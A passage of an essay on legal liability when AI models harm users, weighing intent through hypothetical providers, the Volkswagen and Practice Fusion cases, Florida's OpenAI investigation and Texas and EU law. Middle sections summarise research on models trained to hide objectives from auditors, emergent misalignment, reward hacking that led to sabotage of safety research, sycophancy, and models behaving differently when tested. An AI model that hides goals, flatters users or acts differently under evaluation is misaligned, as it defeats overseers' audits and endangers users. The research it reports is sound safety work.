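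Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, two lawyers who criticised the theory in 1997, argued that the bank case didn't really depend on it, since there was evidence that the bank had deliberately avoided learning the truth. In 2010 a federal appeal court in Washington rejected collective knowledge as proof that a contractor had knowingly submitted false claims. The critics seem right about our provider. It was careless, perhaps grossly so, not to bring three employees together, but nobody there knew that people would die and went ahead anyway. It would be even stranger to combine several people's innocent wishes into a purpose to kill.

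English courts traditionally looked for guilt in a company's "directing mind", which usually meant its directors. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), the House of Lords held that a store manager was too junior to represent a supermarket chain. Since 2023 a company has been guilty of fraud and other economic crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within their authority. The government introduced a bill in 2025 to extend this rule to all crimes.

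The old rule made it hard to convict large companies over deaths. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 and killed 193 people, the manslaughter case against its operator failed because prosecutors could not show that anyone senior enough was personally guilty. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed that requirement. A company is now guilty if the way it organises its activities causes a death and grossly breaches a duty of care, as long as senior management played a substantial part in the breach.

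The Act doesn't require intent or even awareness of the danger, so a grossly careless provider could be guilty. A provider that caused the harm deliberately could be guilty of the same offence but not of murder, because English courts can't convict a company of a crime whose only sentence is life imprisonment. Intent could still increase the company's fine, and its managers could go to prison for murder.

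In Canada, a company commits a crime of negligence if the senior officers responsible depart markedly from the proper standard of care, according to *When AI Kills*, an analysis by the internet-policy clinic CIPPIC. A company commits other crimes if a senior officer takes part in the offence, directs it or fails to stop it, and intends at least partly to benefit the company. Canadian courts have not yet applied these rules to AI. The closest precedents in the analysis are workplace cases, such as that of the mining company Detour Gold, which pleaded guilty to criminal negligence after an employee died from exposure to cyanide.

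Motive makes no difference to whether an individual has committed murder, but the Canadian and American federal rules both give it some weight when the defendant is a company. Suppose the deliberate provider's chief executive tunes the model to kill users because she hates them, knowing that this will ruin the business. She is a murderer, but her company could argue that she wasn't acting for its benefit. That argument would fail if she had expected the deaths to make the company money.

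### Can a company have intentions of its own?

All these rules base the company's state of mind on that of people who work for it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can have beliefs and aims of its own, which may differ from those of most of its members.

Suppose three managers agree to release the tuned model only if it will bring users back and the medical risk is acceptable. Ana thinks both conditions hold. Ben thinks users will return but the risk is too high, while Carla thinks the risk is acceptable but users won't return. If the managers vote on each condition separately, both pass two to one and the company releases the model. If they vote directly on the release, it fails two to one.

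A company that wants its decisions to be consistent often can't follow the majority on every question. List and Pettit conclude that it has to form views as a group, and that we can't work out those views from its members' opinions one question at a time. They think such a group can be responsible for what it does if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand the reasons on each side, and controls what happens. They also worry that if we blamed only individuals, people could organise themselves so that they caused serious harm without anyone being sufficiently to blame.

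The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez disagrees. He thinks that only a company's members intend anything and carry out the acts, though we talk about the company's intentions as if it had a mind. He can explain the managers' vote by saying that three people chose a procedure and accepted its result.

List and Pettit's theory is most useful for deciding what a company aims at over many years, when its rules and incentives remain after the people who wrote them have left. It wouldn't necessarily support the collective-knowledge theory, because List and Pettit think a belief must help guide what an agent does, and our provider had no procedure for combining its three employees' facts. The deliberate provider's managers want the deaths, act together, and control the company, so prosecutors can prove the company's purpose without deciding whether it has a mind.

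### An engineer who acts alone

Imagine the managers want a safe model, but one engineer hates the people who use it. He secretly changes the reward so that answers delaying treatment score highly. No one notices the change, and 800 users die.

The engineer has committed murder, or attempted murder if nobody can trace the deaths. Whether the company is guilty depends on the rule:

- Under the federal rule, tuning the model is his job, but he wasn't trying to benefit the company. If he had also hoped that soothing answers would increase revenue, the company could be liable even if its managers had forbidden the change.
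- Under the Model Penal Code, he is probably too junior to represent company policy, so the company isn't guilty of murder. The head of training might be senior enough.
- In England, prosecutors could use the 2007 Act if senior managers had been grossly careless in letting one person change the reward without review.
- In Canada, the company could be guilty of criminal negligence if the responsible senior officers had departed markedly from proper care.

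The company did not want its users to die, although an employee did. The company's own culpability depends mainly on its safeguards. If a second engineer had to approve every change to the reward, and the murderer forged that approval and hid the evidence from the usual tests, the company resembles the careful provider. If anyone on the team could change the reward and nobody checked, it resembles the careless provider.

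Suppose a vice-president notices the strange scores, suspects that the engineer is trying to hurt people, and keeps quiet because users are coming back more often. Under the Code, a company can be guilty of an offence that a high managerial agent recklessly tolerates. The company could therefore be guilty of murder because the engineer acted purposely and the vice-president recklessly, even though nobody in charge wanted anyone to die.

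### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

In April 2026, Florida began a criminal investigation that may test whether an AI company can be guilty when someone uses its chatbot to kill. Prosecutors say Phoenix Ikner killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University a year earlier. According to FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026), the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says the gunman asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when he would find the most people on campus. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that court filings put more than 200 AI messages into evidence. Ikner's trial was due to start on 19 October.

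Uthmeier's theory is that OpenAI may have aided and abetted the shooting. Under Florida law, someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. He said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", the Florida Attorney General's Office reported in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

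Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also demanded organisational charts, lists of ChatGPT employees and the company's public statements about the shooting. The policies could show what OpenAI knew about the danger, and the charts could show who was senior enough to be held responsible.

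An OpenAI spokeswoman called the shooting a tragedy but denied that the company was responsible. She said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from many public sources and did not encourage illegal or harmful activity (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). She also said that OpenAI had volunteered information to the police. In a civil suit over the same shooting, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

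A serious weakness of the aiding-and-abetting theory is that Florida's standard jury instruction requires an accomplice to have consciously intended that someone commit the crime. Uthmeier asks us to imagine that ChatGPT is a person, but even if a person who gave those answers would have had that intent, it wouldn't follow that anyone at OpenAI did. If staff had tuned the model to help gunmen, they would have been accomplices. Staff who knew that some user would eventually ask for help with a shooting would be closer to our knowing or reckless provider. Florida also recognises manslaughter by culpable negligence, which doesn't require wanting anyone to die and seems a better fit if prosecutors find that managers ignored clear warnings.

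Uthmeier seems to recognise that intent matters. In September he said his office was investigating how much executives had known and asked, "What intentionality was there?" (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). FOX 13 News reported that he expected to send more subpoenas within about a week. On 29 September, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described an investigation into possible criminal charges. No report up to then mentioned charges against OpenAI.

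Uthmeier has also proposed a law to punish companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. It would cover companies with practical control over a model's design, training, deployment or safety settings. The penalties could include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor, and suspension of business in the state. But The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that his office did not specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove.

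Because of that omission, we can't tell which of our providers the law would punish. If prosecutors had to prove purpose, the law would punish only the deliberate provider, which existing law already covers. If they had to prove only that the chatbot took part in a crime, even a careful provider could be guilty. The legislature can't consider a bill before March unless it holds a special session, according to *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (2026).

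## What evidence would show that a provider meant the harm?

Prosecutors have to infer the intent of a company's managers from what the managers wrote and did. In two American criminal cases, companies admitted deliberately setting software to do something that endangered people's health. Neither case involved a chatbot, but investigators would look for much the same evidence in a case that did.

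### Practice Fusion's opioid alerts

Practice Fusion gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records. Drug companies paid it to add alerts that appeared on the doctor's screen during an appointment. In 2016 an opioid maker agreed to pay nearly $1 million for a set of alerts about pain. Court documents call the maker "Pharma Co. X", but Reuters identified it as Purdue Pharma, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020).

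In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), Practice Fusion admitted how the alerts worked. They prompted doctors to record pain scores, suggested a detailed questionnaire for patients who were often in pain, and then offered a menu of nine entries for the treatment plan. One entry was opioid therapy, including extended-release opioids, which carry a greater risk of overdose than faster-acting ones. The menu presented extended-release opioids, physical therapy, and ordinary painkillers as equal options, even for patients who had never taken an opioid and whose pain wasn't severe.

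The alerts appeared about 230 million times between July 2016 and spring 2019. Doctors who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who didn't, and Practice Fusion admitted that the alerts led to extra prescriptions. Without that admission, the higher rate would be weak evidence that the alerts changed prescribing, because doctors with many patients in pain would see more alerts.

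A doctor couldn't have told from the menu that a drug company had helped design it, and a careless designer might have produced the same menu by copying a list of treatments. The evidence of intent was in the provider's emails. One employee calculated that the alerts would bring the client, the opioid maker, 2,777 extra patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue. He told colleagues to leave the return on investment out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. Another employee reported that the client kept returning to "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, as its main objective. In their contract, however, the two companies promised to follow national guidelines and not to encourage the use of the client's products.

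Neither the statement nor the department's press release explains how investigators first learned of the scheme. Dorsey & Whitney's *$145 Million Settlement Shows the Depth of Government’s Effort* (2020) reports that the same Vermont prosecutors had recently settled with another records company, Greenway Health, for $57.25 million and had warned the rest of the industry.

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, of which about $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeited proceeds. The rest settled civil claims, including unproven allegations about other alerts. The company avoided a conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but don't pursue them while the company meets certain conditions. One condition was that it publish documents about its conduct. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine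 in Vermont History* gives the address of a website with more than 400 of them.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, but its engineers couldn't design one that met strict new limits on nitrogen oxides and that enough people would buy, so they wrote software to cheat on the official emissions test. Regulators ran that test in a laboratory, with the car on rollers, and followed a published pattern of speeds. When the software detected the pattern, it turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Engineers later made the software also check the angle of the steering wheel, which stays still when a car is tested on rollers.

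Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem in 2014 by testing cars on real roads. California's regulator spent more than a year asking Volkswagen to explain the results, and employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults. In August 2015, after regulators threatened to refuse approval for the next year's models, one employee disobeyed his supervisors and revealed that the cars controlled emissions differently in the laboratory than on the road.

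The software was far better evidence of cheating than the road tests. It's hard to think of an honest reason to make a car cleaner whenever its steering wheel stays still and its speed matches a government test. The road tests alone didn't prove that anyone had cheated, since a badly designed emissions system might also work worse on the road.

Volkswagen's records showed who had known about the software. According to the statement of facts that the company accepted with its guilty plea, published by the Department of Justice, an engineer warned colleagues in May 2006 that the function was "pure" cycle-beating and absolutely could not be used in the American project. That November, a supervisor listened to employees' objections, approved the software anyway and told them, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012, two other supervisors told engineers to destroy a document that explained how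 it worked. As the company prepared to confess in 2015, about 40 employees deleted thousands of files, though Volkswagen later recovered many of them. Because of the deletions, prosecutors charged Volkswagen with obstruction of justice as well as conspiracy and importing cars under false statements.

We can only estimate how many people the extra pollution killed because, as with our 800 excess deaths, counting deaths would not reveal which ones it caused. *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health* (Barrett, Speth and colleagues, 2015) multiplied the excess emissions per kilometre by the distance the cars had travelled, modelled how the pollution spread, and applied published estimates of how much such exposure raises death rates. It attributed 59 early deaths in the United States to 482,000 cars sold between 2008 and 2015, with a 95% range of 10 to 150.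 *Public Health Impact and Economic Costs of Volkswagen’s Lack of Compliance* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) estimated 5 to 50 deaths from a single year of driving. *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesel passenger vehicles* (Chossière, 2017) estimated that the roughly 2.6 million affected cars in Germany caused about 1,200 deaths across Europe.

### What the two companies wanted

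The legal philosopher Antony Duff proposed testing whether a person intends a result by asking whether they would regard their action as a failure if the result didn't happen. Practice Fusion's sales team would have regarded the alerts as a success if they had raised prescriptions without harming any patients. Volkswagen's managers would have been just as happy if the pollution had harmed no one. In the Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment*, a grand jury alleged that six of the managers had conspired to enrich the company and themselves. Nothing that either company admitted suggests that anyone wanted people to die.

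Both companies therefore seem closer to our reckless or knowing provider than to the deliberate one. Practice Fusion's staff had read federal guidelines that warned of serious harm from long-term opioid use and told doctors to start with immediate-release drugs, but they didn't follow the guidelines when they designed the alerts. The company's data later showed that extended-release opioids were the least effective of the treatments it compared. Volkswagen's employees were evading a limit meant to protect public health. With each application to sell a model, the company signed a statement that its emissions equipment would not cause an unreasonable risk to health.

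It would take more evidence to prove that either company knew people would die. Practice Fusion's spreadsheet included forecasts of patients and revenue, but not of overdoses. In April 2014 Volkswagen employees briefed a supervisor on the fines the company might face, but the statement of facts includes no estimate of deaths. Barrett and colleagues' central figure works out to about one early death for every 8,200 cars. An employee who had done that calculation could have been almost certain that some people would die, but this doesn't show that any employee was. On the admitted facts, both companies seem better described as reckless.

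Prosecutors charged neither company with causing a death. The charges were for kickbacks, deception and obstruction, so prosecutors only had to prove that the companies intended those. The emails made that fairly easy. A prosecutor who suspects a provider of killing its users might also find it easier to prove that the provider lied about its tests than to prove the killing.

### The records an AI provider leaves

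A provider leaves many records when it tunes a model. These include the code that calculates the reward, the instructions for contractors who score sample answers, and the training data. The company usually compares several versions of the model before choosing one, and it keeps test results, staff messages, and a record of who approved the release. Jurors in the *K.G.M.* case relied largely on internal documents of this kind when they found malice.

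The training reward is an obvious place to start. If the instructions tell contractors to give higher scores to answers that delay treatment, that choice needs an explanation. If the aim was to spare people needless trips to hospital, we would expect the instructions to make an exception for chest pain. A reward for return visits is harder to interpret, because a provider that meant the harm could use it to hide its intent.

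Records of the versions a provider rejected could help show whether it meant the harm. Suppose engineers train ten versions that bring users back equally often, and medical tests show that some delay treatment more than others. The knowing provider would choose the safest, since it gains nothing from extra deaths. A provider that chose at random would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the deadliest of ten versions at three releases in a row, so such a run would be suspicious. Investigators would still have to check for other explanations, such as the deadliest version also being the cheapest to run.

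What managers do after the release can also help show whether the provider meant the harm. Suppose deaths fall by half while return visits stay the same. A provider that knew about the deaths but didn't intend them would be relieved, while one that intended them would want to know why they had fallen.

| Provider | Records we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Deliberate | Deaths treated as a measure of success, or efforts to restore the fault after someone fixes it |
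| Knowing | A forecast of deaths that managers saw before approving the release, and a commercial reason for going ahead |
| Reckless | A warning that managers took seriously, and a decision not to investigate it |
| Careless | No warning, no relevant test, and no sign that anyone thought of one |
| Careful | Thorough tests, doctors' reports and monitoring, none of which revealed the fault in time |

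Formal documents may be the least reliable evidence of intent. Anyone who read only Practice Fusion's contract would have thought the company was running a medical project. An AI company could publish a policy against putting engagement before safety while its engineers trained the model with a reward for return visits. The records that staff need for their work are the most likely to be accurate, because engineers have to specify the actual reward to train the model.

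Missing records are harder to interpret. If investigators find no forecast of deaths, the provider may have been careless and never thought to make one, or it may have known the danger and deleted the forecast. Investigators may find traces of a deletion, as they did at Volkswagen, and they can question people who saw the file.

### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

An investigator who can't get the provider's emails might study the model itself. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could discover what a model had learned to pursue. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the automated systems that rate answers during training, even when this made its answers worse for users.

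To do this, they trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in those scorers, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases. The model also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned the general objective as well as the specific habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done, and three of them found the objective. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. In a real investigation, a regulator that can only chat with a model would probably be in a much weaker position than one that can demand the training data.

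*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing methods on a much larger set of 56 models, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, acted as the auditor and could make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary chat alone, it made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised that to 58.0%.

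The results depended heavily on how the researchers had installed the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents describing it were the easiest to audit, and the best tool succeeded with more than 80% of them. The tools helped much less with models that had learned from sample conversations, and hardly at all when the researchers had trained them more strongly not to confess. A deliberate provider would probably use sample conversations or a reward, so its model might be hard to audit. A more capable auditor should do better, but a deliberate provider could also try harder to hide its work.

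One of the behaviours, excessive deference to users, is fairly close to how our soothing assistant behaves. Using ordinary chat, the auditor identified it in 17 of 64 attempts. This rose to 41 when the auditor could read conversations that another automated tool had held with the model.

An investigator who already suspects bad advice about chest pain has a much easier job. Suppose the old model wrongly tells 10% of people with urgent symptoms to wait, and the tuned model tells 18%. Asking each model about 300 test questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The deaths could take years to detect, so it makes sense to test for the bad advice first.

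But even a perfect audit reveals only what the model does or pursues, not what the provider intended. In a study by Marks and colleagues, teams correctly found an objective that was bad for users. The researchers had put it there on purpose, but they wanted to improve safety audits, not to harm anyone. Ordinary training could also produce a similar objective by accident, because it rewards whatever answers the scorers rate highly.

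### Harmful behaviour that nobody asked for

A model can seem malicious when nobody trained it to be. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about violence or AI's attitude to people. When the researchers asked the model questions unrelated to code, its answers sometimes included dangerous advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

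In another version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the model did not become broadly harmful. The code's apparent purpose in the training examples therefore greatly affected what the model learned. The researchers' own purpose in both versions was to see what would happen.

Later experiments came closer to our example. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reported similar results from training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some of these models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025), a model that was allowed to learn to cheat on programming tasks during training also became willing to cooperate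 with malicious users and to sabotage safety research, though its training had rewarded neither.

Suppose a provider accidentally trains its model on thousands of bad medical answers, and the model starts urging users to harm themselves in conversations unrelated to medicine. A jury that read those conversations might well conclude that somebody at the company hated its users. These experiments show that a careless mistake could also produce such conversations.

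The experiments also make that mistake harder to excuse. Before 2025, a careful developer might not have expected flawed code to affect a model's answers about anything else. A developer who trains on such data now has good reason to test for this effect. A malicious developer could also train on flawed code hoping to get a dangerous model, then claim the result was an accident. To distinguish malice from carelessness, we would need evidence of what the developer expected and why they chose the data.

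### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this could endanger users' mental health.

OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that each looked helpful. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seemed to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release checks included no specific test for flattery. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

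On that account, OpenAI looks mostly like our careless provider. The testers' doubts bring it closer to the reckless one, but recklessness requires awareness of a serious danger, and a feeling that something is slightly off may not amount to such awareness. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in calling the episode an honest mistake.

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, that users in the trial had been more likely to come back to the new version daily. If managers approved the update for that reason, OpenAI had the same motive as our knowing and reckless providers. But a company can want return visits without expecting harm, so we also need to know what the managers thought the testers' doubts meant. Messages from the days before the release might show this.

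There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted users to be harmed. OpenAI quickly withdrew the update that made its model flatter users, which is some evidence that it didn't intend harm, since a provider that did would prefer to keep the update. But the flattery had become a public embarrassment, so even a provider that intended harm might have withdrawn it. The flattery itself would look the same whether or not the provider meant harm.

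### What a model's behaviour can prove

Suppose that of every 1,000 providers whose models dangerously reassure people with chest pain, one did it on purpose. Our five providers' models behave identically, so watching a model doesn't change the 0.1% chance that its provider intended the harm.

Suppose investigators find that the model gives safer advice when it appears to be under test. This is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence of cheating than similar behaviour was in Volkswagen's cars, where engineers had written the software to do it. Nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line, and a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Needham and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance.

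The numbers in this example are invented. If the probability that a provider acted deliberately starts at 0.1%, half of deliberate providers would build in such a trick, and 1% of other providers' models would pick it up by accident, then finding the trick in this provider's model raises the probability to about 5%. That is a good reason to demand the provider's records, but nowhere near enough to convict anyone. The result depends heavily on how often models learn the trick by accident.

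Asking the model about its maker wouldn't help much either. Sheshadri and colleagues' models presented themselves as PRISM-4, made by a fictitious company called Nexus Research. A provider can train a model to give a false account of its origins, and a model may also invent a motive for its maker if a user presses it for one. The model's standing instructions are more useful evidence, because a person may have written them. If investigators find an instruction to keep heart patches away from hospital, they have a record of what somebody at the provider wanted the model to do, though they would still need to learn why.

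A model's behaviour is better evidence of its provider's state of mind once the provider knows about that behaviour. Suppose a regulator gives the careless provider convincing evidence on 1 March that its model is killing about 800 users a year. If a small correction would have removed the fault but the model still behaves the same way on 1 June, the managers can no longer say they were unaware, so the provider is now a knowing one. The regulator still couldn't tell from the model whether the managers had left the fault in place to save money or because they wanted the deaths.

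## Should AI laws apply only to intended harm?

Texas and the European Union both ban AI systems that push people into serious harm. A provider breaks the Texas ban only if it intended its system to do so, but the system's effect on people can be enough to break the EU ban.

### What Texas bans

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to physically harm themselves, including by suicide, to harm someone else, or to engage in criminal activity. The ban took effect on 1 January 2026 in the state business code's chapter *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025).

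The act doesn't define "intentionally". In the Texas Penal Code, as in the Model Penal Code, the word covers what a person is trying to do, but not what they merely know will result. A civil court might borrow that definition, and the act's use of the word "aims" supports that reading. The act forbids aiming to encourage the harmful act, so a provider can violate it without wanting anyone to die. If a company trained a companion chatbot to encourage self-harm because distressed users keep talking for longer, it would break the law even if it hoped they would all survive.

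Our soothing assistant encourages a man with chest pain to stay at home, and few people would call staying at home physical self-harm. The deliberate provider could therefore probably tune its model to kill 800 people a year without breaking this ban, though its managers would still be guilty of murder or attempted murder.

Only the state's attorney general can sue under the act, so the families can't. The attorney general must first notify the company in writing and then wait 60 days. If the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its internal policies, the attorney general can't sue. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable, and $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues.

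This ban covers only companies that act on purpose, so a chance to correct violations makes less sense here than in a law about mistakes. If a provider deliberately tuned a chatbot to encourage suicide and 800 people a year were dying as a result, about 130 more would die while the attorney general waited. The provider could then undo the tuning and owe nothing under the act.

If the provider didn't undo it, the penalty would depend on how a court counted violations, which the act leaves unclear. If the court treated the model as one incurable violation that continued for a year, the penalty would be at most $14.8 million, or $18,500 per death. If it treated each death as a separate incurable violation, the penalty could be $160 million.

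### What the EU bans

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the EU's AI Act, contains the current wording of Article 5(1)(a). The ban applies to a system that meets three conditions:

- it uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
- these have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
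- that decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent when they set the fine, so intent can raise the amount even though the ban doesn't depend on it.

The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur describes them as non-binding in *Prohibited practices*. According to the guidelines, an intention to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary. A technique can be "purposefully manipulative" without any person intending it to be, because a model can learn manipulative behaviour from its training data or from a reward based on people's ratings. The guidelines give the example of a well-being chatbot built to keep people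 healthy. If it pushes vulnerable users to exercise without rest or water, and some of them predictably have heart attacks, the ban applies even though the provider didn't intend the harm.

The guidelines also protect providers in some cases. Incidental manipulation doesn't count if the provider took appropriate precautions. A model that sometimes invents false information may not count as deceptive either, especially if the provider warned users, built in safeguards, and neither intended nor deployed the model for sensitive uses such as health. It also matters whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm. So on the Commission's reading, the word "effect" creates something like a negligence standard, not strict liability.

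### The five providers under both laws

The Texas ban probably doesn't cover the soothing assistant, so we need a second model to see the effect of the ban's intent requirement. Suppose each of the five providers instead releases a companion chatbot that encourages some unhappy users to hurt themselves, with the same state of mind as before.

| Provider | Texas, soothing assistant | Texas, chatbot that encourages self-harm | EU, soothing assistant |
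|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Probably legal | Banned | Banned |
| Knowing | Legal | Probably legal | Probably banned |
| Reckless | Legal | Legal | Probably banned |
| Careless | Legal | Legal | Uncertain |
| Careful | Legal | Legal | Probably legal |

"Legal" here means only that the provider doesn't break this ban. In Texas, the knowing provider is certain that its chatbot will encourage self-harm, but it aims to get users to return. The attorney general could argue that a company intends what it knows its product will do, but the word "aims" in the ban would make that argument hard to win.

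In the EU, the deliberate provider's case is easy, because it uses false reassurance to keep sick people away from hospital. The knowing and reckless providers didn't set out to deceive anyone, but their reward trained the model to reassure people falsely, and they went ahead despite recognising the danger. The careless provider could call its model's false reassurance an incidental error, but that argument is weak for a company that skipped a routine medical test.

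The bans cover even fewer providers when a model's advice is simply wrong. Suppose an assistant misstates the safe dose of a heart drug and 800 users die. The Texas ban doesn't apply, even if the provider was careless, because the assistant didn't encourage users to harm themselves. The EU ban may not apply either, because an honest error doesn't look much like a manipulative or deceptive technique. The families could still sue for negligence, or in Europe under the new Product Liability Directive.

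### The case for requiring intent

A company that isn't trying to make people hurt themselves can be fairly confident that it is obeying the Texas ban, whereas a company in the EU has to judge whether its model "appreciably" impairs people's decisions and whether significant harm is "reasonably likely". The Commission's guidelines devote about thirty pages to the EU ban and a related one on exploiting vulnerable people, and they often conclude that the answer depends on the case.

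An intent requirement also allows products that do more good than harm. If an assistant saves 5,000 users a year but kills 800, strict liability or a ban based only on effects could lead its provider to withdraw it or train it to refuse every health question.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the best reasons for considering a person's actual state of mind come from the need to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state can't convict someone of making threats online unless the speaker had some understanding that the words were threatening. Without that requirement, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of being wrongly prosecuted.

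Another argument for requiring intent is that a fine of 7% of turnover is close to a punishment, and a careful provider has done nothing to deserve one. But this only justifies requiring intent for penalties. A regulator can order a provider to repair a model that is killing people without deciding that anyone is guilty, just as a carmaker may have to recall a car whose defect nobody could have foreseen.

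### The case against

The main objection is that an intent requirement leaves most harm uncovered. Suppose again that only one in a thousand dangerously reassuring models was made that way on purpose. Even if Texas widened its ban to include medical advice, the ban would not cover the other 999.

A law limited to intended harm would also be hard to enforce against a company that did intend it. Under the Texas act, the attorney general can ask a company under investigation for a "high-level description" of its system's purpose, but a company that meant to harm its users is unlikely to say so. The evidence is more likely to be in staff messages and in the instructions for the reward used to train the model. The attorney general can demand those too if they are reasonably necessary to the investigation, but only after receiving a complaint through the state's website. There may be no complaint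 if nobody can trace the deaths to the model.

Intent requirements also affect whether companies look for danger. If a law punishes companies that know about a harm, a company may be safer not finding out. If it punishes only companies that want the harm, finding out doesn't affect a company's liability, so the law gives it no reason to pay for testing. Florida's attorney general left open which of these approaches his proposed law would take.

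The Texas act deals with part of this problem. A company isn't liable for a violation it discovers through its own testing, which removes one of the penalties for testing. Read literally, this defence doesn't require the company to fix what it finds, though a court might well refuse to read it that way.

### Damages when most cases fail

Economists have an answer to harm that is hard to prove, and it makes no use of intent. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that a company that sometimes escapes liability should pay more when it doesn't escape, so that on average it pays for all the harm it causes. The right award is

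damages = harm ÷ probability of being held liable.

Suppose each of the 800 families has lost $2 million, but only 1 in 20 can prove that the model was responsible. Each successful family should then receive $2 million ÷ 0.05, or $40 million, of which $2 million is compensation and $38 million is punitive damages. The 40 families who win would receive $1.6 billion in total, which equals the losses of all 800.

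The knowing provider shows why this matters. Suppose its return visits are worth $200 million a year.

| Award to each successful family | Total for 40 families | Provider's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million, compensation only | $80 million | $120 million gain |
| $4 million, with punitive damages equal to compensation | $160 million | $40 million gain |
| $20 million, with punitive damages of nine times compensation | $800 million | $600 million loss |
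| $40 million, the full multiplier | $1.6 billion | $1.4 billion loss |

If the provider pays only compensation, killing 800 people a year is profitable. Applying the full multiplier would require punitive damages of 19 times the compensation, well above the single-digit ratio that the Supreme Court usually treats as the limit. In this example, punitive damages of nine times the compensation are enough to make the provider stop, but punitive damages equal to the compensation are not. A court might also object that the extra money punishes the provider for harm to the other 760 families, which *Philip Morris v. Williams* forbids. A legislature could avoid that objection by collecting the money as a fine.

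The formula does not include the provider's intent. A careless provider whose victims have the same 1-in-20 chance would owe the same $40 million per case. Intent matters only indirectly, because a company that intends harm will usually try harder to conceal it. If the deliberate provider's concealment cut the families' chance to 1 in 50, the award should be $100 million.

### Why some harms shouldn't have a price

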